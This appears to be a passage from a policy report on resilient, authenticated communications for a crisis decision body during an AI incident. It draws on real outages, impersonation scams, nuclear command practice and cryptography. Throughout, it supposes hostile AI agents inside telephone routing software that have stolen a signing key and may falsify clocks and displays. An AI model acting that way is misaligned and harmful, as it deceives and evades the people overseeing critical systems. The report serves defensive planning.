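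Planners rarely know how often a shared fault will occur. Nuclear reactor engineers have the same problem, and one method they use is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause would also disable identical components. If three channels each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, all three fail together about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. These figures apply only to accidents. If an adversary looks for the shared part and attacks it first, planners need to know how likely the attack is to succeed, which they cannot learn from records of past outages.

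A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate systems. The United States had one on 24 November 1961, when the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, lost contact with both the air defence command in Colorado and the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The circuits, which included commercial telephone lines, were supposed to take separate routes, so losing them all at once looked like an attack, and SAC readied its bomber crews for take-off. A B-52 already flying near Thule then reached the radar station by radio and learned that it had not been attacked. All the circuits ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

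### Mapping what the channels share

A dependency map would have revealed that relay station. Staff make one by listing the channels down the side of a sheet and the things a channel might need along the top, then filling in each square by asking the people who run the equipment. After the fictional country adds satellite phones and HF radio, its map might look like this.

| Channel | Mains power beyond a few hours | Central login | The cloud company | Telephone core | Satellite timing | Remote software updates |
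|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For logins | Yes |
| Mobile phone | Yes | No | Ask the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite phone to satellite phone | To recharge | No | Ask the operator | No | Ask the operator | Yes |
| HF voice radio with its own generator | No | No | No | No | No | Only if staff allow them |
| Courier | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A column of yeses marks a fault that could disable several channels at once. "Ask the operator" is the most useful entry in the table because it shows where nobody in government knows the answer. Telephone companies increasingly run parts of their core networks on rented cloud computers, so a minister's mobile may depend on the same company as her video calls. FEMA points out that disruption to an upstream system can affect everything downstream of it, and that the fault may begin with a third party.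 Staff therefore have to ask the supplier's suppliers the same questions, and continue until the answers repeat.

People outside engineering tend to overlook that communication systems depend on accurate time. Many mobile masts take their clock from navigation satellites and drift out of step with their neighbours some hours or days after losing the signal. A common login system rejects any computer whose clock is more than five minutes wrong, so an attacker who falsified the time could lock staff out of an otherwise working service.

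The map should also include the tools for repairing each channel. On 8 July 2022 a mistake during an upgrade stopped the whole network of Rogers, a Canadian telephone company with more than 12 million customers. Its mobile and fixed services shared one core, and the separate network that engineers used to reach the equipment relied on the same core. Many of the engineers also carried Rogers phones, so the company had to give out SIM cards from its competitors. Canada's telecoms regulator had to warn the public that the regulator's own telephone lines were affected. When Facebook cut itself off from the internet in October 2021, staff reported that their badges no longer opened doors, so the map should also include any electronic lock on the secure room in the capital.

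### The outages of November 2026

In six days that month the United States had several large failures, each involving a different kind of shared part. On 12 November email, video meetings and file storage in Microsoft 365 failed together. Microsoft (2026) traced this to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had shifted traffic from Teams, its video and chat service, onto the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, which adds load to the remaining servers. An agency with email as its primary channel and Teams as its alternate would have had no independent backup that day. The outage lasted 24 hours, and its effects continued through the weekend.

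The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights in the country for more than four hours. It traced the failure to a single router in Arkansas. The agency's head later told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) adds that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, routine equipment work at one place overloaded a national system.

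The third failure, that of the National Security Agency's classified network, NSANet, bears most directly on a decision body. It became public on Tuesday 17 November. The NSA described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical work was unaffected. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (ABC News, 2026) carried an Associated Press report in which a defence official said the network was offline. But *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites one person familiar with the problem who said the network still worked intermittently, and another who said it had been unstable for weeks.

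Officials blamed the repair of security flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause. Senator Mark Warner, an opposition Democrat with access to intelligence briefings, also thought the evidence pointed to legitimate security work, which makes the official account more credible. That account doesn't explain the weeks of instability, if the report of them is right.

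During the interruptions to the NSA's classified internal network, the login service was the bottleneck. The agency told staff to arrive at staggered times because tens of thousands of people signing in each morning would overload the network, and by Tuesday evening it had closed the campus to most of them. Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) reports that the network was working on Wednesday, but leaders were still holding people back because logging in strained it more than anything else. A crisis cabinet is likely to hit the same limit, since an emergency makes everyone sign in at once, so at least one of its channels should work without a central login.

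The disruption lasted three days. The agency told staff in a recorded voicemail message that by Friday 20 November it was running under "normal conditions, with exceptions", according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). Backup centres elsewhere in the country were to continue signals intelligence work, but the Georgia site also had interruptions, so distance alone had not isolated it from the fault. Officials told CNN that several backup systems and alternative networks could still reach the president securely while he travelled in Asia, according to Inquisitr's *NSA Net goes down, disrupting classified communications, CNN reports* (2026). There is no public information about what the agency's own employees used to exchange secrets in the meantime.

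AI may have contributed to this indirectly. Warner said that AI now finds flaws across enormous numbers of systems and puts organisations under pressure to patch them all at once. Whether AI found the PHP flaws is unknown. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning about haste from former security officials. If technicians update a decision body's video service and satellite phones on the same night, one bad update can disable both. Updating one channel and waiting a few days before updating its fallback avoids this, but leaves the fallback exposed to a known flaw for those days. That risk is worth taking for a channel with few connections to the outside, but probably not when the flaw is serious and the channel faces the internet.

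### A blackout in Portugal

Late in the morning of 28 April 2025, mainland Portugal and Spain lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Most Portuguese customers had no power until that night. Mobile service faded during the afternoon as the batteries at the masts ran down. The civil protection authority texted warnings, but many people received them late or not at all. Battery radios became the most dependable source of news.

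Portugal has a separate emergency radio network for police, firefighters and ambulances, SIRESP. It also failed in places, and the government later announced that it would replace the system. SIRESP had failed before, in June 2017, when a forest fire at Pedrógão Grande killed 66 people and burned the cables connecting the network's stations. The state then gave several hundred stations a satellite link as a fallback, but a station with a satellite link still fails when its battery runs out, and the state bought far fewer mobile generators.

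The blackout shows why the map should record how long each channel will keep working. Mobile phones still worked at noon, so a planner who tested them then would have marked them as independent of the mains, but by evening they had failed. The staff should therefore ask what would still work after one hour, after eight hours and after three days. Generators help only while their fuel lasts, and filling stations need electricity to pump more. Ministers could still meet in person in Lisbon despite the technical failures, and they did so that day.

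### A thin link that survives

Nuclear planners accepted long ago that they could not protect all their communications, so they chose to protect a small part of them very well. The president and commanders normally use ordinary high-capacity links, but the United States also keeps low-capacity links that should survive an attack, and it sends only a few kinds of short coded message over them. The emergency messages that radio enthusiasts hear on the Air Force's HF network are often about 30 characters long, which would take about three seconds to send at 75 bits a second. The messages can be this short because they only have to select an order from plans that every recipient already holds.

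The US Navy's communication with submarines is an extreme example of relying on separate channels. From 1989 to 2004 the Navy ran transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan at a frequency low enough to penetrate deep seawater. A three-letter group took around fifteen minutes to send, so the system could do little more than tell a crew to come up and listen on a faster channel. The Navy's E-6B aircraft now reach submarines nearer the surface by flying in tight circles and transmitting from a trailing wire several kilometres long.

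Aircraft serve as command posts because an enemy cannot easily target them. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history for the US Defense Department, describes how the Strategic Air Command (SAC) came to want them. By 1953 SAC had gone through three communications systems and was satisfied with none. In the later 1950s it took a risk on equipment near the limits of the technology. Costs rose sharply, schedules slipped, and by 1960 SAC still thought its links highly vulnerable. It began planning a command system for use after an attack, with its own airborne posts. SAC kept at least one such aircraft in the air at all times from February 1961 until July 1990.

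Nuclear command systems are still expensive. In 2024 the Air Force awarded a contract worth about $13 billion to replace its four E-4B flying command centres. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising US nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost more than $70 billion over the ten years to 2034. Most of that pays for protection against nuclear blast and jamming, which an AI incident would not cause. An emergency decision body can copy the cheap elements, a simple separate link and a printed list of numbered orders.

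In the fictional country, such a list might have forty entries. "Order 12, group B, 12 hours" could mean that the telephone company should isolate the northern exchanges for the next 12 hours. The staff would write the entries beforehand with the companies that must carry them out. Like any prepared plan, the list will not cover a crisis that nobody foresaw, so the link must also be able to carry a plain sentence, even if slowly.

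An HF station costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Staffing costs more, because keeping one operator on duty day and night takes about five trained people, and two sites need ten. A country could save money by training duty officers and soldiers who already work nights, though they would be less practised. Modern HF radios also contain software, and a radio that downloads its updates over the same office network as everything else is no longer independent of the other systems.

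### Leaving a channel that still works

FEMA's four levels cover what to do when a caller cannot get through, but not when a channel works and may have an intruder on it. US officials had to improvise after learning in December 2020 that Russian intelligence had used a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds to enter many agencies. The Associated Press later reported that the hackers had reached the email of the acting secretary of homeland security, and that he and other senior officials moved to freshly wiped phones and Signal. Their email still worked. Signal was a reasonable alternative, but it runs largely on Amazon's cloud and stopped working for many users when that cloud failed in October 2025.

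The threshold for leaving a channel should be low. Suppose that moving the meeting would delay the body by ten minutes, and that holding it in front of an intruder would set the body back ten hours. Moving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an intruder exceeds one in sixty. If the new channel is slow enough to bring the total delay to an hour, the threshold rises to one in ten. Both thresholds fall well short of proof, and a body that waits for engineers to confirm the intrusion will nearly always wait too long. The NSANet reports suggest another trigger. When a network works on and off for weeks, staff have no clear moment to abandon it, so the rule could set one, such as the third unexplained interruption in a day.

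An adversary could exploit a low threshold for switching channels by raising a false alarm that moves the body from a good channel to a worse one. Two restrictions reduce this risk. The order to switch may name only a level on the card that every member carries, never a new number, link or address, so a forged order can at worst send members to one of their own genuine channels. Members also confirm the order on the new channel, using an agreed proof of identity, before they discuss anything there.

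The next level down is also often the wrong choice. If the telephone core is under suspicion, moving from video to mobile phones would take the body closer to the intruder. The members should go to the highest level on their card that does not depend on the suspected part, which they can find using the dependency map if the staff have printed it. In the fictional country that afternoon, with both the cloud company and the telephone core in doubt, members outside the capital would use satellite phones and the rest would meet in one room.

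The country's rule might read like this. Any member may switch to the next channel at once and announce it there. The duty officer may move the whole body without consulting the chair, because a duty officer is awake at every hour and the move is easy to undo. The person presiding may also move the body. A supplier may advise a move but not order one. After the time the duty officer logs for the move, no decision or order on the old channel counts, but a clerk keeps listening there for members who missed the change and tells them only which level to use. Only the full body may decide to shut down a whole network, as opposed to no longer talking on it, because a shutdown could cut the body off from people it needs to reach.

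It should be harder for the body to return to a channel it has abandoned than to leave it. OpenAI's agents were back on its rebuilt service within days, so the fact that a channel works is weak evidence that it is no longer compromised. The body should return only by a vote of a quorum, after engineers who do not run the channel have examined it and reported in person or over an independent link. Until then, members should keep using the slower line.

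## Proving who is speaking and that an order is genuine

Members who have moved to a slower line have fewer ways to recognise one another. A satellite phone carries only a compressed voice, and anyone with a few minutes of a minister's recorded speeches can now use software to imitate the minister. Members therefore need authentication, proof that a message comes from the stated sender and that nobody has altered it. Most people accept much weaker evidence, as two recent impersonations of senior officials show.

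### A false secretary of state and a false prime minister

In mid-June 2025 somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened a Signal account under the name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to the State Department, as reported in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department believed that the impostor was using AI to produce the messages and wanted information or access to accounts. Lee (2025) reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that one official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

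The targets had only a name and a voice to judge by. Signal lets users type any name they like, and the targets could not question the caller through a voicemail. A foreign minister with doubts could have asked staff to call the State Department on a number the ministry already used. The same check would have exposed whoever had recently impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls. That impostor seemed to have her phone contacts but was not calling from her number.

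A more elaborate fraud came to light in Singapore in May 2026. The victim received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes what followed. An email sent through a public email service asked for urgent funds connected with the Strait of Hormuz and enclosed a letter of guarantee that appeared to bear Wong's signature. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom call with people who appeared to be the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister and several foreign officials. Someone posing as a lawyer then persuaded him to transfer at least S$4.9 million, which *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) gives as US$3.8 million.

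The photograph, letter, signature and faces on his screen all came from the same people, so they could not independently confirm one another. The non-disclosure agreement gave him a reason not to ask anyone else. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. Doing so before the transfer would have saved the money.

The police later obtained a recording of the meeting, which they analysed in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). All the speech came through one account and did not match the speakers' lips. The fake officials could not have answered an unexpected question, because the scammers had recorded the speech beforehand, including closing remarks in which the false Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance. A live imitation could answer questions, however, so a question is a reliable test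 only if the answer is secret.

The FBI's public notice *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces such approaches back to 2023. The impostor typically texts about something the target knows well and almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app. Requests for money, documents, introductions or login codes come later. The fictional country's rule would block the move to the app, because an order to switch may name only a level on the members' printed card.

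The impostor may also have worked in government. Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of Michoacán state in October 2026 on charges of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). A former official would presumably know how his colleagues talk to each other, so a caller who remembers old jokes and shared meetings hasn't proved his identity either.

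### Calling back on a known number

The FBI advises anyone who gets such a message to find the person's number independently and call it. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) explains that the number on the screen is unreliable because callers can forge it, as they can a display name.

The person receiving the call hangs up and calls back using the number on a paper list she already had, preferably from another phone. On some landlines, a call stays open for a while if only one side hangs up, and British fraudsters have exploited this by playing a dial tone and then pretending to answer the victim's next call. In the fictional country, the interior minister's deputy could have exposed the false postponement with one call to the duty officer. The body's rules could require that call, so that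 no change to a meeting's time or place counts until the member has confirmed it with the duty desk.

Calling back proves only that the telephone network connected the call to whoever now controls that number. Criminals regularly persuade phone companies to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, and the agents in the fictional country are inside the software that routes calls. A call back on the mobile network could therefore reach the impostor again, and the person checking the order would wrongly believe she had verified it. The call should go over a channel that does not depend on the suspect part of the network, such as a satellite phone, or the parties should use a proof that works over any channel.

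### Challenge and response from a paper list

Challenge and response is a test in which one party asks for a secret answer that only the genuine other party can give. The FBI recommends a similar but simpler method for families, a secret word. Anyone who overhears the word can repeat it, so it protects against an eavesdropper only once. Armies have therefore long used printed tables that supply a new answer each time.

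Suppose the 21 people in the fictional country's body each carry a card with 200 numbered lines, each followed by three random letters. The duty officers hold a copy of each card. At a quarter past five, someone who sounds like the defence minister rings the desk, and the duty officer asks for line 47. The minister has memorised a private number, 3, which she adds to any line number she is given, so she reads the letters on line 50, "Papa, Juliet, Delta". The duty officer checks them against the copy, and both black out the line. The minister then tests the duty officer in the same way, using a separate list on the back of the card.

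The private number protects against misuse of a stolen card. A thief would read out line 47, and the duty officer would see that the answer came from the wrong line. The US president's nuclear identification card reportedly has a similar feature, with several meaningless codes printed beside the valid one so that only a president who remembers the valid code's position can use the card.

The minister has to test the duty officer too, because otherwise an impostor could ring her, claim to be the desk, and collect answers. But even two tests do not stop an impostor who relays everything. He rings the desk as the minister and the minister as the desk, then passes each question to the party who can answer it, so both sides think they have checked the caller. A person could hardly do this without audible delays, but software that imitates both voices might. A correct answer shows that the genuine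 card holder is somewhere on the line, but someone may still be relaying the call.

If all 21 people carried the same list, any of them could impersonate any other, and one theft would expose everybody. Giving every pair of people a separate list would take 210 lists (21 × 20 ÷ 2). Giving each person one list, shared only with the duty desk, would take 21, and the duty officer could connect members after testing each of them. The desk's copies would be the most useful to a thief, so they belong in a safe.

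### What the odds look like

There are 26 × 26 = 676 possible two-letter answers, so an impostor who guesses at random has a 1 in 676 chance of being right. If he tries once with each of 20 recipients, the chance that he gets through to at least one is 1 − (675/676)²⁰, or about 2.9%. That chance rises with the number of attempts, and AI agents can place thousands of calls.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | 20 attempts | 40 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
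|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters | 676 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 77% |
| Three letters | 17,576 | 0.11% | 0.23% | 5.5% |
| Four letters | 456,976 | 0.004% | 0.009% | 0.2% |

Genuine members also make mistakes. If a tired minister misreads her card 5% of the time, she will be rejected once in 20 calls with one attempt, but only once in 400 with two attempts that each use a new line of the card. Requiring three letters and allowing two attempts is therefore better than requiring two letters and allowing one, because it rejects the minister less often and makes an impostor less likely to succeed. After two failures, the receiver should hang up and call back over an independent channel. The receiver should not lock the member out, because an adversary could then exclude any minister by calling and giving wrong answers in her name.

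How far a correct answer can be trusted also depends on the share of calls that come from impostors. Suppose that only one in ten calls claiming to come from a minister is genuine. If a cloned voice convinces the listener 80% of the time and a real one 98% of the time, recognising the voice raises the chance that the caller is genuine only from 10% to 12%. A correct two-letter answer, which genuine callers give 95% of the time, raises it to 98.6%.

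That last figure assumes that nobody has stolen a card. If one impostor in a hundred had a stolen card and could use it, a correct answer would raise the chance that the speaker is genuine only to about 90%, and a longer answer would barely improve it. Beyond three letters, money is better spent on keeping track of the cards.

### Attaching the proof to the order

An impostor relaying messages between two parties can change what they say after they have identified each other. To prevent this, the proof that an order is genuine has to depend on the order's content. In a shared-key code, both parties hold the same secret, and the sender combines it with the message to produce a short tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Computers use functions too long to work out by hand, but a simple version needs only a pocket calculator.

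Suppose that each complete order on the body's printed list has its own number below 997, and that isolating the northern exchanges for 12 hours is number 212. The staff have given the telephone company a sealed sheet of secret number pairs, and the next unused pair, number 8, is 345 and 678. The sender multiplies the order number by the first secret number and adds the second, which gives 345 × 212 + 678 = 73,818. She divides this by 997 and uses the remainder, 40, as the tag. She sends "pair 8, order 212, tag 040", and the company's engineer repeats the calculation.

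An impostor who wants to turn order 212 into order 213 has to raise the tag by the first secret, which he doesn't know. The message he intercepted fits 997 different pairs of secrets, and each pair gives a different tag for order 213, so he can only guess, with one chance in 997 of being right, however good his computers or his mathematics. The sender must never use a pair twice, because anyone who intercepts two orders sent with the same pair can work out both secrets with school algebra. Soviet code-makers made a similar mistake in 1942, when they printed some pages of one-time secrets more than once, and American codebreakers later read parts of thousands of messages.

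Using each pair once also stops replay, in which an adversary records a genuine message and sends it again. If the body reconnects the exchanges and later has to isolate them again, an adversary could resend the earlier "reconnect" order with its correct tag, but the engineer would refuse it because she has already crossed out its pair. A message that an adversary intercepts and delays is harder to catch, because its pair is still unused when it arrives. The sender should therefore include an expiry time in the order, and the engineer should check it against a watch, since the agents may control the clocks on her screens.

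With a shared secret, the engineer can't use the tag to prove to a court or another company that the body gave the order, because she could have calculated the tag herself.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature removes that limitation. The sender keeps a private key and gives everyone a public key. Her device reduces the message to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but only the private key can produce the signature.

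Signatures also need far fewer secrets. For 21 people to give orders to 30 companies and agencies would take 630 shared secrets but only 21 private keys. But receivers must be sure that a public key really belongs to the minister, and the private key must stay private, unlike the signing key that OpenAI's agents obtained in July. Printing a short form of each public key on the paper roster helps receivers detect false public keys, but not stolen private ones.

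| Method | What the parties need beforehand | What a correct result shows | How an impostor can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call back | A paper list of numbers | Somebody who controls that number answered | Rerouting the call or taking over the number |
| Challenge and response | Matching lists | A list holder is on the line | Relaying the answers, or stealing a list |
| Shared-key code | The same secret at both ends | A holder of the secret sent this exact order | Stealing the secret |
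| Digital signature | The sender's public key | A holder of the private key sent this exact order, as anyone can verify | Stealing the private key, planting a false public key, or a mathematical advance |

### Lost cards and coerced holders

After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, FBI agents collecting evidence reportedly took his nuclear identification card along with his clothes. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bill Clinton, later wrote that Clinton's card went missing for months. An official came regularly to inspect it, but each time a presidential aide told him that the president had the card and was too busy to see him. Inspectors therefore need the holder to show them the card, even if staff vouch for it.

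Revocation means telling everyone to stop accepting a particular card or key. In an emergency, the notice has to reach people whose lines may be down, and they must be able to tell that it is genuine. The person who reports the loss cannot prove her identity with the missing card. The fictional country could keep a sealed spare set for each seat at both sites, and let any duty officer cancel a card at once on the holder's word. A false report would then use up a few minutes and a spare card. Each card should also expire on a printed date, perhaps monthly, to limit the harm if a cancellation notice never arrives. Digital certificates raise the same difficulty, because a device with no connection cannot check whether a certificate is still valid. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the device should accept or refuse certificates it cannot check.

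A card holder may also be speaking under threat. She can signal this with a duress word, an innocent-sounding phrase that is memorised and never printed. For example, the defence minister might mention that her eyes are tired while reading out the correct letters. The listener then continues the conversation as normal, follows none of her orders, and sends help.

Duress signals fail when the listener explains them away. In 1942 the Germans captured a Dutch radio operator who worked for SOE, the British sabotage organisation, and made him keep transmitting. He left out the security check meant to show he was free. London noticed the omission but went on trusting his messages, and sent more agents into German hands. The deception lasted well over a year, and the Germans captured about fifty agents, most of whom they killed. The staff in London wanted the network to be working, and they had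 no rule that a missing check must be treated as proof of capture. A duty officer waiting for a minister's call will also want to believe it is genuine, so she needs such a rule in writing.

### Two checks on a nuclear order

According to former officers' public accounts, when a US president calls to give a nuclear order, an officer at a military command centre first has to establish that the caller is the president. The officer reads out a two-letter challenge, and the president answers from a card. The officer doesn't ask whether the order is wise, and the card doesn't unlock any weapon.

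The command centre then sends a short coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. To check that the message is valid, at least two people compare codes in it with codes the crew keeps in a locked safe. This confirms only that the message came from the command system. The crews never speak to the president and cannot test whether he gave the order. Either check could pass when the other should have failed. For instance, if an impostor fooled the command centre, the centre would send the crews a valid message.

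An emergency body has the same two stages. The duty officer knows who voted, but the telephone engineer knows only that the tag is correct. If agents controlled the device that calculates the tags, they could send orders that the company would accept as genuine, without impersonating any minister. This is a reason to use a paper sheet and a calculator that two people operate together.

Each added check stops more false orders but also rejects more real ones, so no number of checks can eliminate both errors. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this as the "always/never" dilemma of nuclear command, in which weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Suppose an order must pass every check, and each check independently rejects 2% of real orders and accepts 1% of false ones. One check stops 2% of real orders, two stop about 4%, and three stop almost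 6%. The share of false orders that get through falls from one in a hundred with one check to one in ten thousand with two and one in a million with three.

Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had settled this conflict in favour of "always" by setting the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has disputed this. Nuclear planners favoured "always" because an enemy who expected a real order to fail might be tempted to attack. An emergency body can usually put checking first, since a company that delays a genuine order for ten minutes to check it has seldom done irreparable harm. The number of checks should depend on how hard the act is to undo. One correct tag could be enough to isolate an exchange for 12 hours, while an order to wipe its software might need tags from two seats and a voice confirmation.

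### When one of the seven is lying

All of this establishes who a member is, but a genuine member can still tell different colleagues different things, or an impostor with a stolen card can hold a seat. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows when the others can still agree. In its scenario, generals, some of them traitors, surround a city and communicate by messenger. All loyal generals must end up with the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the plan he sent.

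When three members talk in separate calls, one of them may be unable to tell who is lying. Suppose the prime minister tells the energy minister to isolate the exchanges, and the interior minister then tells her that the prime minister told him to leave them on. She cannot tell whether the prime minister gave two different orders or the interior minister is lying. Lamport and his colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, no procedure can protect three participants from one traitor. More than two-thirds of the participants must be loyal, so a group needs at least seven members to tolerate two traitors.

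With seven people, the method takes 156 messages for one order. The chair gives the order to the six other members. Each of them tells the other five what they heard, making 30 reports, and each listener passes each report on to the remaining four, making another 120. Every member then applies a majority rule to the messages they received. At ten seconds a message, with only one call at a time, the talking takes 26 minutes.

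Signatures change the result because nobody can misreport a signed order. If the interior minister claims that the prime minister told him something else, he has to produce the prime minister's signature on that order. If the prime minister signed two conflicting orders, all the loyal members see both and fall back on an agreed default. Loyal members can then agree however many traitors there are. Even if five of the seven members were traitors, the other two would act alike. For a body that votes, however, the useful limit is three traitors, because four would be a quorum.

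This gain depends on participants being able to tell when a message is missing, as Lamport and his colleagues assumed. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) proved that if messages can be delayed without any known limit, signatures no longer help, and seven members can again tolerate only two traitors. Since an AI incident may delay messages this way, the body needs fixed deadlines after which a missing vote counts as absent. Paper lists don't provide signatures, because each list can prove a message genuine only to the person who holds the matching copy.

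A meeting in one room avoids most of this problem, because nobody can tell three colleagues one thing and three colleagues another without the rest hearing. A shared HF frequency does much the same for members who can receive each other directly. Both take less effort than 156 phone calls, and the best reason to prefer a conference to a chain of private conversations is that everyone hears the same statements.

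### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Governments' secure telephones, software updates and login systems rely heavily on public-key methods, which include digital signatures. The security of these methods depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 takes seconds, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes somewhat longer. No publicly known method could factor numbers of more than 600 digits in a practical time on an ordinary computer. In principle, a forger could therefore work from the public key alone, and only the amount of computation required prevents this.

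On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any particular program, and were there from the start. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards institute NIST chose because they should resist future quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

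They did not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses affect secrecy, signatures or both, how much easier an attack becomes, or whether anyone has carried one out. The weaknesses are probably in public-key methods, because the remedy they recommend is to change those methods.

Three days earlier the NSA and two other US agencies had said that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use but present no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. That reassurance does not cover an attack by one capable state on one cabinet's telephones, which would not be widespread. The companies also seem to see some urgency, since they moved the replacement of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The federal government's deadline is 2030. On the same day as the agencies' statement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US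 networks to "immediately accelerate" the change and told them to remove several unapproved methods, some of which commonly secure websites, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

An early press report, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), linked the warning to research that Anthropic had just released on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. The companies have since said that the weaknesses are unrelated to that research. The lattice results still matter because they concern the encryption meant to replace current methods. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already hopeless in practice. They expect the attack to improve, and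 recommend continuing the change while combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

Shared-key methods have no public key for an attacker to work backwards from, and they have fared better, though AI has made some progress against them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The attack does not affect the full version, which real systems use.

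The letters on a random paper list do not come from any calculation, so knowing the first hundred tells an attacker nothing about the next, and no theorem an AI might prove would change that. Staff must make the lists with something random, such as dice, or with a computer that has never joined a network. Two dice of different colours give 36 combinations. If 26 of these are assigned to letters, producing the 600 letters on one side of a card takes about 830 throws, or a little over an hour.

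Someone has to deliver paper lists before the crisis, the lists run out, and a thief can photograph them without anyone noticing. They also don't keep conversations secret, so an adversary who can break a satellite phone's encryption would still hear the ministers argue. The fictional country therefore also needs encrypted telephones with encryption methods it can replace, and should use the paper lists to prove identity if those methods fail.

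### Genuine orders that are wrong

On the morning of 20 February 1971, an operator at the US national warning centre in Colorado loaded the wrong tape while trying to send broadcasters the weekly test message. Radio and television stations across the country received notice that the president had declared a national emergency, along with the correct codeword for that day, "hatefulness". The operator then took about forty minutes to send a cancellation with the right codeword. Many stations protected the public from the false alarm by ignoring the alert, contrary to their instructions.

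Nobody had forged anything that morning, and better authentication would not have helped. Authentication also cannot show that the sender is of sound mind. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It held that he did not need to know, which is consistent if the crew's only job is to check that the message is valid.

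The Singapore victim's case shows that a deceived sender can pass every test. His bank received instructions from its real customer. He was not under threat, so he would not have used a duress word, and he believed he was helping his government.

Requiring codes from two members for any serious order gives some protection. One person's error, or a threat to one person's life, is then not enough to issue the order, and the second member has a moment to ask why it is being given. The requirement works less well against deception, because the second member may have been looking at the same false display.

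## Checking whether the data feeds are telling the truth

Two ministers looking at the same false display will agree with each other, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation. The display in the fictional country's secure room may be false, because it still shows every telephone exchange working but the northern mayor's driver says otherwise. Challenge and response cannot settle the matter, because the driver may be who he claims to be and still be wrong.

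American officers faced a harder version of this problem in 1979 and 1980, when their screens showed hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles that did not exist. A real attack might have left them only minutes to act. They correctly judged the alerts to be false every time. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated at the request of the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained how they did so in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The government has since declassified many officials' memos from the time.

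### Two ways to detect a missile

The warning system belonged to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. Its satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, and its ground radars then tracked the missile. A satellite can mistake a fire for a missile motor, and a radar can mistake falling space debris for a warhead, but hardly any harmless event would produce both signals at the places and times a real missile would.

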